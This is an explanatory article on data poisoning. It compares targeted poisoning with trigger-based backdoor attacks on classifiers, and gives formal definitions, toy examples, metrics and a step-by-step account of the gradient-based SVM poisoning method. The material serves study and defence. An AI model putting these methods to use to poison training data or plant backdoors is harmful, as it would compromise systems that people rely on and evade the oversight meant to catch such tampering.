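# Targeted Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks: Misclassifying One Input versus Controlling Every Input with a Trigger

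## Training data as a route of attack

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained machine-learning model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. Two kinds of poisoning aim at particular mistakes. Targeted poisoning makes the model give a wrong output on one or a few inputs chosen in advance, and the attacker does not alter those inputs when the model is used. A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave on any input that contains a trigger, which is a mark the attacker has chosen, but behave normally on all other inputs.

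*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for computer worms. It also lists a few cases outside the laboratory. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter. In another case, someone submitted near-copies of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service for sharing malware samples, which caused that ransomware family to be misclassified. Both models kept learning after release from data that strangers sent. Vassilev and colleagues consider such attacks difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, but they point to work showing that a person with little money could control a fraction of the public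 datasets that developers train on.

### What a classifier learns from its examples

Take a classifier for road signs, the sort of component a self-driving car needs. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced the trigger approach, trained one on 8,612 photographs of American signs. Each sign came with a label: stop, speed limit or warning. Learning from examples with the answers attached is supervised learning, and it comes down to a minimisation. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th photograph, $z_i$ for its label, $S$ for the number of photographs and $F_\Theta$ for the network, where $\Theta$ stands for all its adjustable numbers (the parameters). A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the network's answer lies from the label, and training looks for the parameters that make the total loss smallest:

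$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\right)$$

A common choice of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 on a photograph labeled "stop", the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, so training can reduce the loss most on examples that the network currently gets badly wrong. The training program starts with some initial parameters and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to lower the loss, but it doesn't find the exact minimum for a large network.

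Each example contributes one term to the sum, and the formula is the same whoever supplied it. An example that an attacker has added or altered (a poison) therefore affects the parameters in the same way as a legitimate one. The number of poisons that the attacker can place is the poison budget, which is best given both as a count and as a share of the data. For example, 86 poisons added to Gu and colleagues' photographs would make up about 1% of the set. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes the weakness in statistical terms. Many learning methods assume stationarity, meaning that the training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will later receive, and an attacker who controls some of the examples can easily break that assumption.

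A neural network that classifies photographs has roughly two parts. The earlier layers, called the feature extractor, turn a photograph into a list of numbers that record which shapes and patterns are present. The last layer or layers use that list to pick a label. If the numbers are treated as coordinates, each photograph is a point in a space, and the network divides that space into a region for each label. The border between two regions is called the decision boundary. Training moves the boundary until most of the training examples lie on the correct side, so someone who can place examples in the training data can also move the boundary.

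Nobody can check a large network by reading its parameters, so people test it on labelled photographs kept out of training and count how many it gets right. In Gu and colleagues' version of this test, the user accepts the model only if its accuracy on the held-out set reaches some threshold $a^*$. Their honestly trained network scored 90.0%. A model's accuracy on inputs that the attacker has not altered is called its clean accuracy. Testing on held-out data is a sensible way to find accidental failures, since a model that has merely memorised its training photographs does badly on new ones. But it can miss sabotage, because the score is an average and covers only the inputs that somebody thought to include.

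### Poisoning and evasion

An attacker can also leave training alone and alter an input once the model is in use. This is evasion. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, took an honestly trained sign classifier and computed a pattern of black and white stickers for a real stop sign. Their program searched for a pattern that stayed small and still pushed the classifier towards a wrong label of the researchers' choosing, averaged over many views of the sign from different distances and angles. With the stickers on, the classifier gave the wrong label on every laboratory image and on 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. (Products on the road may be harder to fool. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial systems and found some that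 worked every time against certain functions, but much lower success overall.)

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a loss on a fixed set of photographs. Evasion can use the same loss, but it adjusts a photograph while the parameters stay fixed. A poisoning attacker changes the parameters indirectly, by altering some of the training photographs so that the victim's own training run, while working correctly, produces faulty parameters.

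A backdoor attack can look the same as evasion on the road, since either may use a sticker on a stop sign. They differ in how the attacker chooses the sticker's design. An evasion attacker designs a pattern to exploit the weaknesses of an honestly trained network, while a backdoor attacker picks any mark and makes the network learn to react to it. Gu and colleagues used a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as one of their triggers. The square lowered an honestly trained network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. On a network they had poisoned to mislabel any sign with the square, accuracy on marked signs was 1.3%.

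Evasion also requires access to the input, which the attacker sometimes lacks. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to reject a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages, but can send emails to people inside an organisation and so add to the data that trains the organisation's filter.

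### Availability and integrity

Computer security has long classified attacks by what they damage, and *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) did the same for machine learning. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes effectively unusable. An integrity attack gets particular inputs past a system that should stop them. Barreno and colleagues were thinking of intrusion detectors and spam filters, which separate hostile inputs from harmless ones. By 2010 they were linking integrity to false negatives (hostile inputs that pass as harmless) and availability mostly to false positives (harmless inputs that the system blocks). They also distinguished causative attacks, which influence training, from exploratory attacks, which do not, and placed attacks on a spectrum from targeted to indiscriminate according to how many inputs the attacker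 wanted to affect.

One of their examples shows how little a causative integrity attack may need. A spammer who plans to send the advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first mails the victim an innocent message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages look identical to a filter that only registers which words occur. If the filter trains on the innocent message as good mail, it will tend to let the advertisement through.

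Later work kept this vocabulary. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio and colleagues, 2012) used it to classify its own attack, which raised a classifier's overall error. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of such attacks, still sorts them into causative and exploratory. But definitions based on false negatives don't help much with a road-sign classifier, which has no hostile class, and the current meanings of integrity and availability are broader. For Vassilev and colleagues, an integrity violation makes the model produce outputs that serve the attacker's objective, and an availability violation denies other users a service they can rely on.

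If poisons lowered the sign classifier's accuracy from 90% to 60%, that would be an availability violation, and testing on the held-out photographs would reveal it at once. Damage on this scale need not take many poisons. Shafahi and colleagues cite an experiment by Steinhardt and colleagues in which changing 3% of the training set reduced test accuracy by 11%, even with strong defences in place. If the classifier remained 90% accurate but misread the stop sign at one particular junction, that would be an integrity violation, and testing on the held-out photographs would very likely miss it.

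### Who writes the labels, and what the attacker can see

The simplest way to poison the sign classifier is to mislabel training images. Gu and colleagues pasted their yellow square onto photographs of stop signs and labeled them "speed limit". This is a dirty-label attack, and anyone who checks the images labeled "speed limit" may notice the stop signs. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples keep labels that a human checker would accept. For example, an attacker could make changes too faint to see to a photograph of a speed-limit sign and keep the label "speed limit".

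Clean labels matter because attackers often can't control the labels. Malware analysts may accept a file from anybody but get its label from antivirus software. Shafahi and colleagues note that a clean-label attacker could leave poisoned images on the web and wait for a data-collection program to pick them up. They also explain that research on targeted poisoning concentrates on this harder case because an attacker who controls the labels can add the target input to the training data with the wrong label, and the model will memorize the mistake. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, divide attacks more finely into those that change only labels, only inputs, or both, and they put most backdoor attacks under "both".

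Attackers also differ in how much of the victim's system they can see. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the design of the network. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study the case mainly to learn how much damage an attack could do at worst. An attacker who cannot see the victim's model can train a surrogate model on similar data, craft poisons that work against the surrogate, and hope that they work on the real model too. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, reports that most poisoning attacks without full access use this method. Many attacks assume partial knowledge. Shafahi and colleagues' attacker knows the network and its parameters but not the training data, which is plausible when the victim builds on a well-known public network.

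### Three ways to come by a model

What the attacker can access depends on how the victim obtains the model, and Cinà and colleagues' survey distinguishes three settings. In training from scratch, the victim trains the model itself, starting from random parameters, but collects the data from outside sources. For example, if a firm gathers its sign photographs from the web, an attacker can target the model through those photographs.

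In fine-tuning, the victim downloads a network that someone else has trained and adapts it with a smaller dataset, often training only the final layers and leaving the feature extractor unchanged. This saves a great deal of computing, but either the new data or the downloaded network can carry an attack. Gu and colleagues tested an attack through the downloaded network. They took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained it on clean photographs of Swedish signs. Its accuracy on Swedish signs still dropped when the trigger was present.

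Outsourced training gives the attacker the most freedom. The victim gives a contractor the dataset and a description of the network, and the contractor sends back the parameters. A dishonest contractor can add poisons, change the training program's settings or even, as Gu and colleagues allow, write in parameters by hand. The victim's remaining protection is to test the model on photographs that the contractor has never seen. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) observe in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that researchers have mostly designed attacks on overall accuracy for the other two settings, because a contractor who returned a useless model would fail this test.

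### NIST's classification, and two attacks that look alike

Vassilev and colleagues classify the poisoning of training data by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs. Targeted poisoning changes its predictions on a small number of chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning makes it behave as the attacker chose whenever an input contains the trigger. They also list model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the parameters directly, but this category is defined by its method and can have any of these effects. In a road sign classifier, availability poisoning shifts the whole decision boundary, so many signs are misclassified. Targeted poisoning changes the boundary only in a small region around one stop sign. A backdoor moves any stop sign with a yellow square into the "speed limit" region.

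People confuse targeted and backdoor poisoning partly because researchers use the terms inconsistently. "Targeted" can mean that the attacker picks the input or the wrong label. Gu and colleagues use it in the second sense, for backdoors. Shafahi and colleagues write that the target input gains a "backdoor" into the wrong class, although their attack has no trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe both attacks as acting on "a small set of target samples", which fits targeted poisoning but understates the reach of a backdoor, since a trigger is meant to work on every input that carries it, including future ones.

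The better reason for confusing the two attacks is that both are integrity violations that leave clean accuracy nearly intact. Gu and colleagues' yellow-square network scored 89.3% on clean photographs, against 90.0% for the network without a backdoor, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The clean photographs contain no yellow squares, so testing on them never triggers the backdoor. In Shafahi and colleagues' main experiment, which used a classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish, targeted poisoning lowered accuracy from 99.5% by 0.2% on average and by 0.4% at worst. One extra mistake among their 1,099 test images changes accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and in real use the chosen input need not be in the victim's test set.

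Average accuracy can stay intact while accuracy on individual classes changes. In the yellow-square network, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose from 91.0% to 93.3%. A buyer who checked each class might wonder about the speed-limit signs, but could not tell from the drop whether the cause was a trigger, poisoning aimed at a single chosen sign, or an unlucky training run.

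## The formal definitions and what separates them

Targeted poisoning and backdoor attacks differ in how they make the model behave on inputs that a clean-accuracy test leaves out. Formal definitions describe that behaviour exactly and show that the two attacks have more in common than their names suggest.

### Targeted poisoning

Let $f(x)$ be the label that the victim's trained model gives to an input $x$, and $f_0(x)$ the label that an honestly trained model would have given. In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks a target input $x_t$ and a wrong label $a$ for it, then tampers with training so that

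$$f(x_t) = a \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[f(x) \neq f_0(x)\right] \leq \varepsilon$$

Here $x \sim \mathcal{D}$ means that $x$ is a random draw from the ordinary inputs the model receives in use, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.01. The condition on $x_t$ defines the attack, and the condition on ordinary inputs keeps it hidden. Requiring $f$ and $f_0$ to agree on every input except $x_t$ would be too strict, because the model may well also misclassify other inputs close to $x_t$, such as a second photograph of the same stop sign taken a moment later.

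In many papers, the attack only has to keep clean accuracy high, which is a weaker condition than agreement with an honest model. Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on a fifth of all inputs if their mistakes fall on different inputs. Experiments mostly report clean accuracy because agreement is awkward to measure. The victim never trains the honest model, and two honest training runs that start from different random parameters will also disagree on some inputs.

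Learning theorists state the attack as a game. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, use this version:

1. The adversary chooses a distribution of labelled examples.
2. Chance supplies a training set and, independently, one target example from that distribution.
3. The adversary looks at both and changes up to a fraction $\eta$ of the training set.
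4. The learner trains on the result.
5. The learner wins if its model labels the target correctly.

This game places no condition on other inputs, so a guarantee that holds here also holds against attackers who have to keep clean accuracy high. The usual theory of learning assumes that the training data and the test example are independent, whereas this adversary, unlike the learner, knows the test example when choosing the poisons. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, make this difference in knowledge part of the definition.

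### Backdoor attacks

A backdoor needs one more ingredient, a trigger map $T$, which turns any input into the same input with the trigger on it. For the yellow square, $T$ takes a photograph of a sign and returns the photograph with a square on the sign. Another common choice blends a fixed pattern faintly into the whole image, so that each pixel is, say, 90% photograph and 10% pattern. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) uses this blend as its example of a trigger. The attack succeeds if

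$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[f(T(x)) = a \;\middle|\; \text{the correct label of } x \text{ is not } a\right] \geq 1 - \varepsilon'$$

and if the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, in the same sense as before. The number $\varepsilon'$ is the share of triggered inputs that the attacker is willing to lose.

The attacker fixes $T$ before training, whereas an evasion attacker, as Cinà and colleagues point out, computes the pattern afterwards.

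Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, require that the trigger leave the correct label unchanged. A stop sign with a yellow square on it is still a stop sign, but if the attacker repainted it as a speed-limit sign, the label "speed limit" would be correct. They also count only inputs whose correct label differs from the attacker's, and *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) similarly restricts its success condition to "eligible" triggered inputs. Dropping this restriction inflates the measured success rate. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would give 10% of the triggered inputs the attacker's label.

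### The same definition with a property in place of a map

Gu and colleagues did not use a trigger map in their definition. They let $\mathcal{P}$ be a function that returns 1 if an input has some property of the attacker's choosing and 0 if it doesn't, and they let $l(x)$ be the label that the attacker wants for $x$. The attack succeeds if the model passes the user's accuracy test and

$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } \mathcal{P}(x) = 1: \quad f(x) = l(x) \neq f_0(x)$$

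For the yellow square, $\mathcal{P}(x) = 1$ whenever the sign in the photograph has the square on it. The label $l(x)$ can be the same for all inputs or vary with the input. For example, an attacker could swap two labels, so that the network classifies marked stop signs as speed limits and marked speed limits as stop signs. Taken literally, the definition requires the network to assign $l(x)$ to every input with the property. The yellow-square network would not meet it, because some marked stop signs did not get the label the attacker wanted. The version with probabilities fits real attacks better.

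However, the definition sets no lower limit on how many inputs have the property. If $\mathcal{P}(x) = 1$ only for $x = x_t$, the condition reduces to $f(x_t) = l(x_t) \neq f_0(x_t)$, which together with the accuracy test is targeted poisoning. (Gu and colleagues let the attacker control the whole training procedure, but that concerns how the attack is carried out, not the resulting model.) At the other extreme, $\mathcal{P}$ can hold for an unlimited number of inputs containing the trigger, including photographs not yet taken.

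The theoretical paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a backdoor whose "trigger" is a single input $x^*$. The attacker starts with a function $f$, receives a randomly drawn $x^*$, and must produce a function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ at $x^*$ but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender then gets either the original function with a random input or the altered function with $x^*$, and has to tell which. Although the paper calls this a backdoor, $f^*$ meets the definition of targeted poisoning. The attacker edits the function directly instead of changing training data, but Christiano and colleagues still modeled one of their main proofs on an earlier proof about targeted poisoning.

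The single-point case also explains some confusing terminology. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes its attack on one unmodified photograph as a backdoor "only triggered for a specific image". *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) treats the target image and the added pattern as two kinds of trigger mechanism. This usage is consistent if a trigger is any property of an input, but less helpful if a trigger is something an attacker can add.

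Gu and colleagues' definition relies on a property, which picks out a set of inputs but doesn't specify how an input gets into the set. A stop sign might have a yellow square because the attacker stuck it there or because somebody else did. The map $T$ adds a way for the attacker to move an arbitrary input into the set.

### Two questions

The attacks differ in how many inputs the tampering affects and in whether the attacker alters the input at test time. These are separate questions with two main answers each, which gives four combinations.

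| | The attacker leaves the input alone | The attacker alters the input |
|---|---|---|
| **One input, or a short list** | Targeted poisoning: the model misreads one particular stop sign | The model misreads one particular stop sign, but only with a sticker on it |
| **An open-ended set of inputs** | The model misreads every stop sign of some natural kind, such as rusty ones | Backdoor attack: the model misreads any stop sign with a sticker on it |

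The rusty signs are an example of a subpopulation attack. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022) describes such attacks as a generalisation of targeted poisoning in which the adversary knows which group the test input will come from, but not which input it will be.

An attacker could combine one sign with one sticker because the sign would pass every inspection until the attacker put the sticker up. Formally, this is targeted poisoning with $T(x_t)$ as the target input, so the attacker would need to know in advance what the marked sign will look like to the camera.

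(There is also a question about the wrong label. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, separate attacks that need a specific wrong label from those for which any wrong label will do. Both targeted poisoning and backdoors come in both versions, so this doesn't help to tell them apart.)

### Is the number of inputs essential?

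Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, identify the same two differences and rank them. They put altering the input at test time "first and foremost". They call the number of inputs "not essential", because an attack without a trigger could also make the victim misclassify a collection of images. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, also divide their survey by test-time access, into training-only attacks and attacks on both training and testing.

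The mathematics partly supports treating the difference as one of degree. The objective in *Witches' Brew* is a sum over any number of target images, and its single-target experiments are the case where the sum has one term. Muñoz-González and colleagues treat specificity as a continuous range from targeted to indiscriminate.

But adding more targets does not turn targeted poisoning into a backdoor. An attacker who wants to target twenty photographs needs to have all of them before training, and success on them implies little about a twenty-first. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that simply mirroring the target image usually defeated the single-image attacks they tested. A backdoor has to work on photographs the attacker has never seen, so the model must learn a rule rather than a set of exceptions. A subpopulation attack also needs a rule, although it has no trigger. It therefore seems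 better to distinguish attacks by whether the attacker must know the affected inputs in advance than by how many inputs are affected, and on that basis targeted poisoning and backdoors differ in kind.

The difference that Schwarzschild and colleagues put first is also less basic than it looks. A trained model maps inputs to labels, so it gives a marked sign the same label whoever put the mark there. Suppose road crews in one town already put yellow squares on signs they have inspected. A model that misreads signs with yellow squares is then the result of a subpopulation attack in that town and of a backdoor attack elsewhere, even though its parameters are the same in both places. Someone who examined the model could in principle discover which inputs it gets wrong, but not whether the attacker plans to put stickers on signs.

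The number of affected inputs therefore describes the model's behavior, whereas altering inputs at test time is something the attacker does. Which matters more depends on what the defender can do. A defender who inspects models or training data needs to know whether to look for a rule that applies to any input with the trigger or an exception for one input. A defender who can prevent tampering with inputs cares most about whether the attack requires it.

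In practice, the ability to alter test inputs and a broad range of targets tend to go together. Geiping and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the backdoor attacker must alter test inputs but doesn't have to know them beforehand. Goldblum and colleagues note that this access lets a backdoor affect a much broader range of inputs. That may be why most of the literature studies attacks that either misclassify one unaltered input or use a trigger to control many.

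### One optimisation problem for both attacks

Cinà and colleagues write both attacks as a single optimisation problem with two levels. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \;\; \alpha\, L(V, \Theta^*) - \beta\, L(V_t, \Theta^*) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \Theta^* \in \arg\min_{\Theta} \; L(D \cup D_\delta, \Theta)$$

The inner problem, on the right, is the victim's usual training, run on the clean data $D$ together with the poisons $D_\delta$. The attacker's changes to the poisons, $\delta$, must come from a permitted set $\Delta$ (for example, changes too faint to see).

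The attacker solves the outer problem, on the left. $V$ is a set of ordinary examples, and $V_t$ contains the examples that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. In targeted poisoning, $V_t$ is the unmodified target input; in a backdoor attack, it is a set of images with the trigger added. The attacker can choose only $\delta$, not $\Theta^*$, knowing that the victim will then train on the result. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 1, −1 or 0, depending on the goal.

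The signs depend on what the attacker wants and which labels the loss uses. Both attackers want a small loss on ordinary examples with their correct labels, since otherwise someone would notice. The attacker maximises the objective, so the term $\alpha L(V, \Theta^*)$ must increase as the loss shrinks, which gives $\alpha = -1$.

If the attacker wants a particular label $a$ on $V_t$ and the loss is measured against $a$, the attacker again wants the loss to be small. The term $-\beta L(V_t, \Theta^*)$ already has a minus sign, so $\beta = 1$. If any wrong label will do, the natural choice is to measure the loss against the correct label and make it large, which requires $\beta = -1$.

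The survey swaps these values of $\beta$, giving $\beta = -1$ for attacks on a chosen label and $\beta = 1$ for attacks that accept any wrong label, for both targeted poisoning and backdoors. To see the problem, suppose that the loss against the attacker's label is 0.1 when the attack succeeds and 2.3 when it fails. With $\beta = 1$, success contributes −0.1 to the attacker's score and failure contributes −2.3, so the attacker prefers success. With $\beta = -1$, the contributions are 0.1 and 2.3, so the attacker would prefer failure.

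This is almost certainly a slip. Earlier in the same survey, Cinà and colleagues formulate targeted poisoning and backdoors separately, both as minimising $L(V, \Theta^*) + L(V_t, \Theta^*)$. This is equivalent to maximising the negative of the sum, so $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 1$. Muñoz-González and colleagues also maximise the negative of the loss when they measure it on the attacker's labels, and they explain that the attacker is minimising that loss. The survey's signs for attacks on overall accuracy, where $\beta = 0$, are correct. Perhaps someone applied the same pattern to $\beta$ and forgot the minus sign in front of it.

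With the signs corrected, the two attacks have the same formula and differ only in $V_t$. For targeted poisoning of one known image, $V_t$ is the attacker's entire target, so the attack succeeds if the loss on it is low enough. For a backdoor, $V_t$ is a sample of images to which the attacker has added the trigger, and the attack must also work on all other images with the trigger. A backdoor attack can therefore solve the optimisation problem perfectly on $V_t$ and still fail because the effect does not generalise.

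The formula describes the attacker's aim, but not necessarily the method. Solving it exactly means working out how each small change to a poison would alter the result of an entire training run. This takes far too much computation for a large network, so targeted attacks use approximations. The simplest backdoor attacks don't optimise anything, because pasting a fixed trigger onto some images and changing their labels is often enough.

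### A toy example

Suppose that inputs are numbers between −3 and 3, and that the correct label is "negative" below zero and "positive" above it. The training examples lie at −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the closest training example. The attacker wants it to label −2.4 as positive, so they add one poisoned example at −2.4 with that label. The classifier now labels inputs between −2.7 and −2.2 as positive, because they are closer to the poisoned example than to −3 or −2. This interval covers about 8% of the range, and nothing changes outside it.

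More clean data would reduce the damage further. With a training example at every hundredth, one poison between two neighbours would affect an interval only 0.005 wide, less than a tenth of a percent of the range, but the model would still misclassify the target. This is the crudest form of targeted poisoning, in which the training set contains a copy of the target with a dirty label.

For the backdoor, take a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. Suppose that the ordinary features give every input a score $s$ between −3 and 3. There is one more feature, $u$, which is always 0 in clean data. It might be a corner pixel that is black in every photograph. If this feature has a weight of 4, the total is

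$$s + 4u$$

When $u = 0$, the total is $s$, so the classifier's answers on clean inputs don't change. When the attacker sets $u = 1$, the total is at least $-3 + 4 = 1$, so the classifier labels every negative input positive. No test on clean data could reveal the weight, because the classifier always multiplies it by zero there.

Poisons can produce such a weight for the same reason. Clean examples always multiply it by zero, so it has no effect on their loss and they don't keep it small. The attacker adds negative inputs with $u = 1$ and the label "positive", and training can fit them by raising the weight on $u$. The poisons need to include inputs whose scores are very low without the trigger. If the lowest such score were −2, a weight of 2.5 would fit all the poisons, but an input that scored −2.8 without the trigger would score −0.3 with it and keep its correct label.

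Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this for linear classifiers. If the data leave some directions of the input space unused and the trigger shifts inputs along one of them, a learner that fits the poisoned training set as well as it can will, with high probability, acquire the backdoor. They describe this as learning two classifiers in one. The number of poisoned examples that suffices depends on how complex the classifier is and how reliable the attack should be, but not on the amount of clean data, so they can be a vanishing share of the training set. With enough unused dimensions, even a random direction works as a trigger.

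Their theory also covers cases that favour the defender. In the toy example, if the training program capped the weight on $u$ at 2, an input with a score of −3 would reach only −1 and stay negative. The learner could not fit some of the poisons, and that failure would be a warning. Manoj and Blum prove a similar result for triggers that are small compared with the gap between the two classes.

A nearest-neighbour classifier can also be backdoored if it has the extra feature $u$ and the trigger sets $u$ to 10. The attacker again adds a single poison labelled positive, now at $-2.4$ with $u = 10$. Any triggered input is at most 5.4 away from the poison and at least 10 away from every clean example, so it is classified as positive. Clean inputs are all much closer to clean examples than to the poison, so they keep their labels. This poison lies outside the clean data, whereas the earlier one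 lay among the clean data and changed only a small interval. The type of classifier therefore does not by itself determine whether a poison causes a targeted error or a backdoor.

The linear classifier has more difficulty with the single target. If its only input is the original number, it can label −2.4 as positive only by moving its threshold below −2.4, which also makes it label −2 and −1 as positive. The attack would work on the target but violate the condition on ordinary inputs. Targeted poisoning needs a classifier flexible enough to misclassify the target without changing its labels for ordinary inputs, and a linear layer can be that flexible when it has many features.

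### What the success rates count

Papers on both attacks report a success rate as a percentage, and the two percentages measure different things. For a backdoor, *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) gives the usual definition: the share of triggered test inputs to which the model gives the attacker's label. The experimenter trains one model, adds the trigger to thousands of test images and counts. The result estimates the probability in the definition of a backdoor,

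$$\Pr_{x}\left[f(T(x)) = a\right] \quad \text{for one trained model } f$$

with $x$ drawn from inputs whose correct label is not $a$.

Targeted poisoning has only one input to test, and the model either gets it wrong or doesn't. To obtain a percentage, the experimenter has to repeat the whole attack with new poisons and a new training run. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials for most of their experiments, each with a randomly chosen target image, and report the share that succeeded:

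$$\Pr_{\text{trials}}\left[f(x_t) = a\right] \quad \text{with a new } f \text{ and a new } x_t \text{ in each trial}$$

Starting afresh for each test example matches what the attacker can do. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that this kind of adversary may spend the full poison budget on one test example and use different poisons for the next.

Suppose both attacks have a success rate of 90%. The backdoor attacker has poisoned one model and can make it misread about 900 out of 1,000 marked signs. The targeted attacker has poisoned 100 models, and 90 of them each misread a single sign. Despite the equal success rates, the backdoor attack can cause about a thousand times as many misreadings per poisoned model.

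The uncertainties differ as well. At a true success rate of 90%, a targeted attack measured over 100 trials has a standard error of 3 percentage points, while a backdoor tested on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.3 points. But all those images go through the same model, so the smaller figure doesn't account for how much the backdoor's strength might vary if the victim trained again on the same poisoned data.

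The choice of targets also affects what a targeted success rate measures. The rate estimates the share of inputs an attacker could successfully target if the targets were chosen at random, but not if the experimenter picked one convenient target. Hanneke and colleagues make a similar point about earlier theoretical work, which showed how to raise the error on a specific input from, say, 1% to 50% but left open what fraction of inputs is vulnerable.

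Schwarzschild and colleagues score both attacks by trial. In each backdoor trial, they add the trigger to one randomly chosen image and check whether a newly trained model misclassifies it. This makes the two attacks' success rates comparable, but it doesn't show what fraction of triggered inputs a given model misclassifies. An attack would score 50% if every model it produced failed on half of all triggered inputs, but also if half of its models failed on every triggered input and the rest had no backdoor.

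## How targeted poisoning makes one chosen input fail

An attacker who can't add the target input to the training data with a wrong label needs a less direct method. Most known methods of this kind are based on an attack that didn't target any particular input.

### One poison against a support vector machine

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a 2012 paper by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, attacks a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary and keeps the margin on either side as wide as it can. The classifier gives each input $x$ a score $f(x)$, which is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other. The correct label $y$ is either 1 or −1. Training uses the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$, which is zero for inputs well inside the correct side and grows as an input moves towards and past the boundary.

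The attacker adds a single poison $x_c$, with a label that stays fixed throughout. To measure the damage they also collect $m$ ordinary examples, called a validation set. They then look for the position of $x_c$ that does the most harm:

$$\max_{x_c} \; \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\left(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\right)$$

Here $f_{x_c}$ is the classifier that results from training with the poison at $x_c$. The search is a gradient ascent:

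1. Copy an example from one class and give it the other class's label.
2. Train the classifier on the clean data plus this copy.
3. Work out how the validation loss would respond if the copy moved slightly in each direction.
4. Move the copy a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, retrain, and repeat until the gains become negligible.

The third step is hard because moving the poison affects the validation loss mainly by changing the outcome of training. Biggio and colleagues used the fact that, in a support vector machine, only the examples on or inside the margin, or on the wrong side of the boundary, determine the boundary. As long as the same examples keep the same roles, a tiny movement of the poison shifts the boundary smoothly, and a system of linear equations gives the size of the shift. A large step could change which examples matter, so the steps have to stay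 small.

They tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using three pairs: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. Each classifier had 100 training images, and the attacker had 500 validation images. In the runs they present in detail, one poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack visibly changed the poisoned image as it ran. For instance, a 7 labeled "1" developed a straighter lower stroke, so it looked more like a 1.

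The attack used only one poisoned example among about a hundred, or about 1% of the training set. But the attacker knew the whole training set, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic. The poisoned example also had a wrong label, and the results varied considerably between random samples of digits.

The attack was also indiscriminate. The sum runs over a random sample of ordinary digits, so the search puts the poison wherever it causes the most errors overall.

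### Replacing the sum with one term

Aiming the attack at one input takes a change to the sum and nothing else. Muñoz-González and colleagues relabelled the validation examples with the labels that the attacker wanted and searched for poisons that made the loss on them small. If the attacker cares about a single target input $x_t$ and wants the label $a$ for it, the relabelled set has one member:

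$$\max_{x_c} \sum_{k=1}^{m} L\left(x_k, y_k;\, \hat{w}(x_c)\right) \quad \longrightarrow \quad \min_{x_c} \; L\left(x_t, a;\, \hat{w}(x_c)\right)$$

The parameters $\hat{w}(x_c)$ still come from the victim's ordinary training on the poisoned data.

Their own experiment fell between the two because it targeted a whole class. They tried to make a classifier of handwritten digits classify 8s as 3s. With 1,000 training images and up to 40 poisoned images (just under 4% of the data), the error on 8s rose from about 20% to about 50%, and most of the misclassified 8s were classified as 3s.

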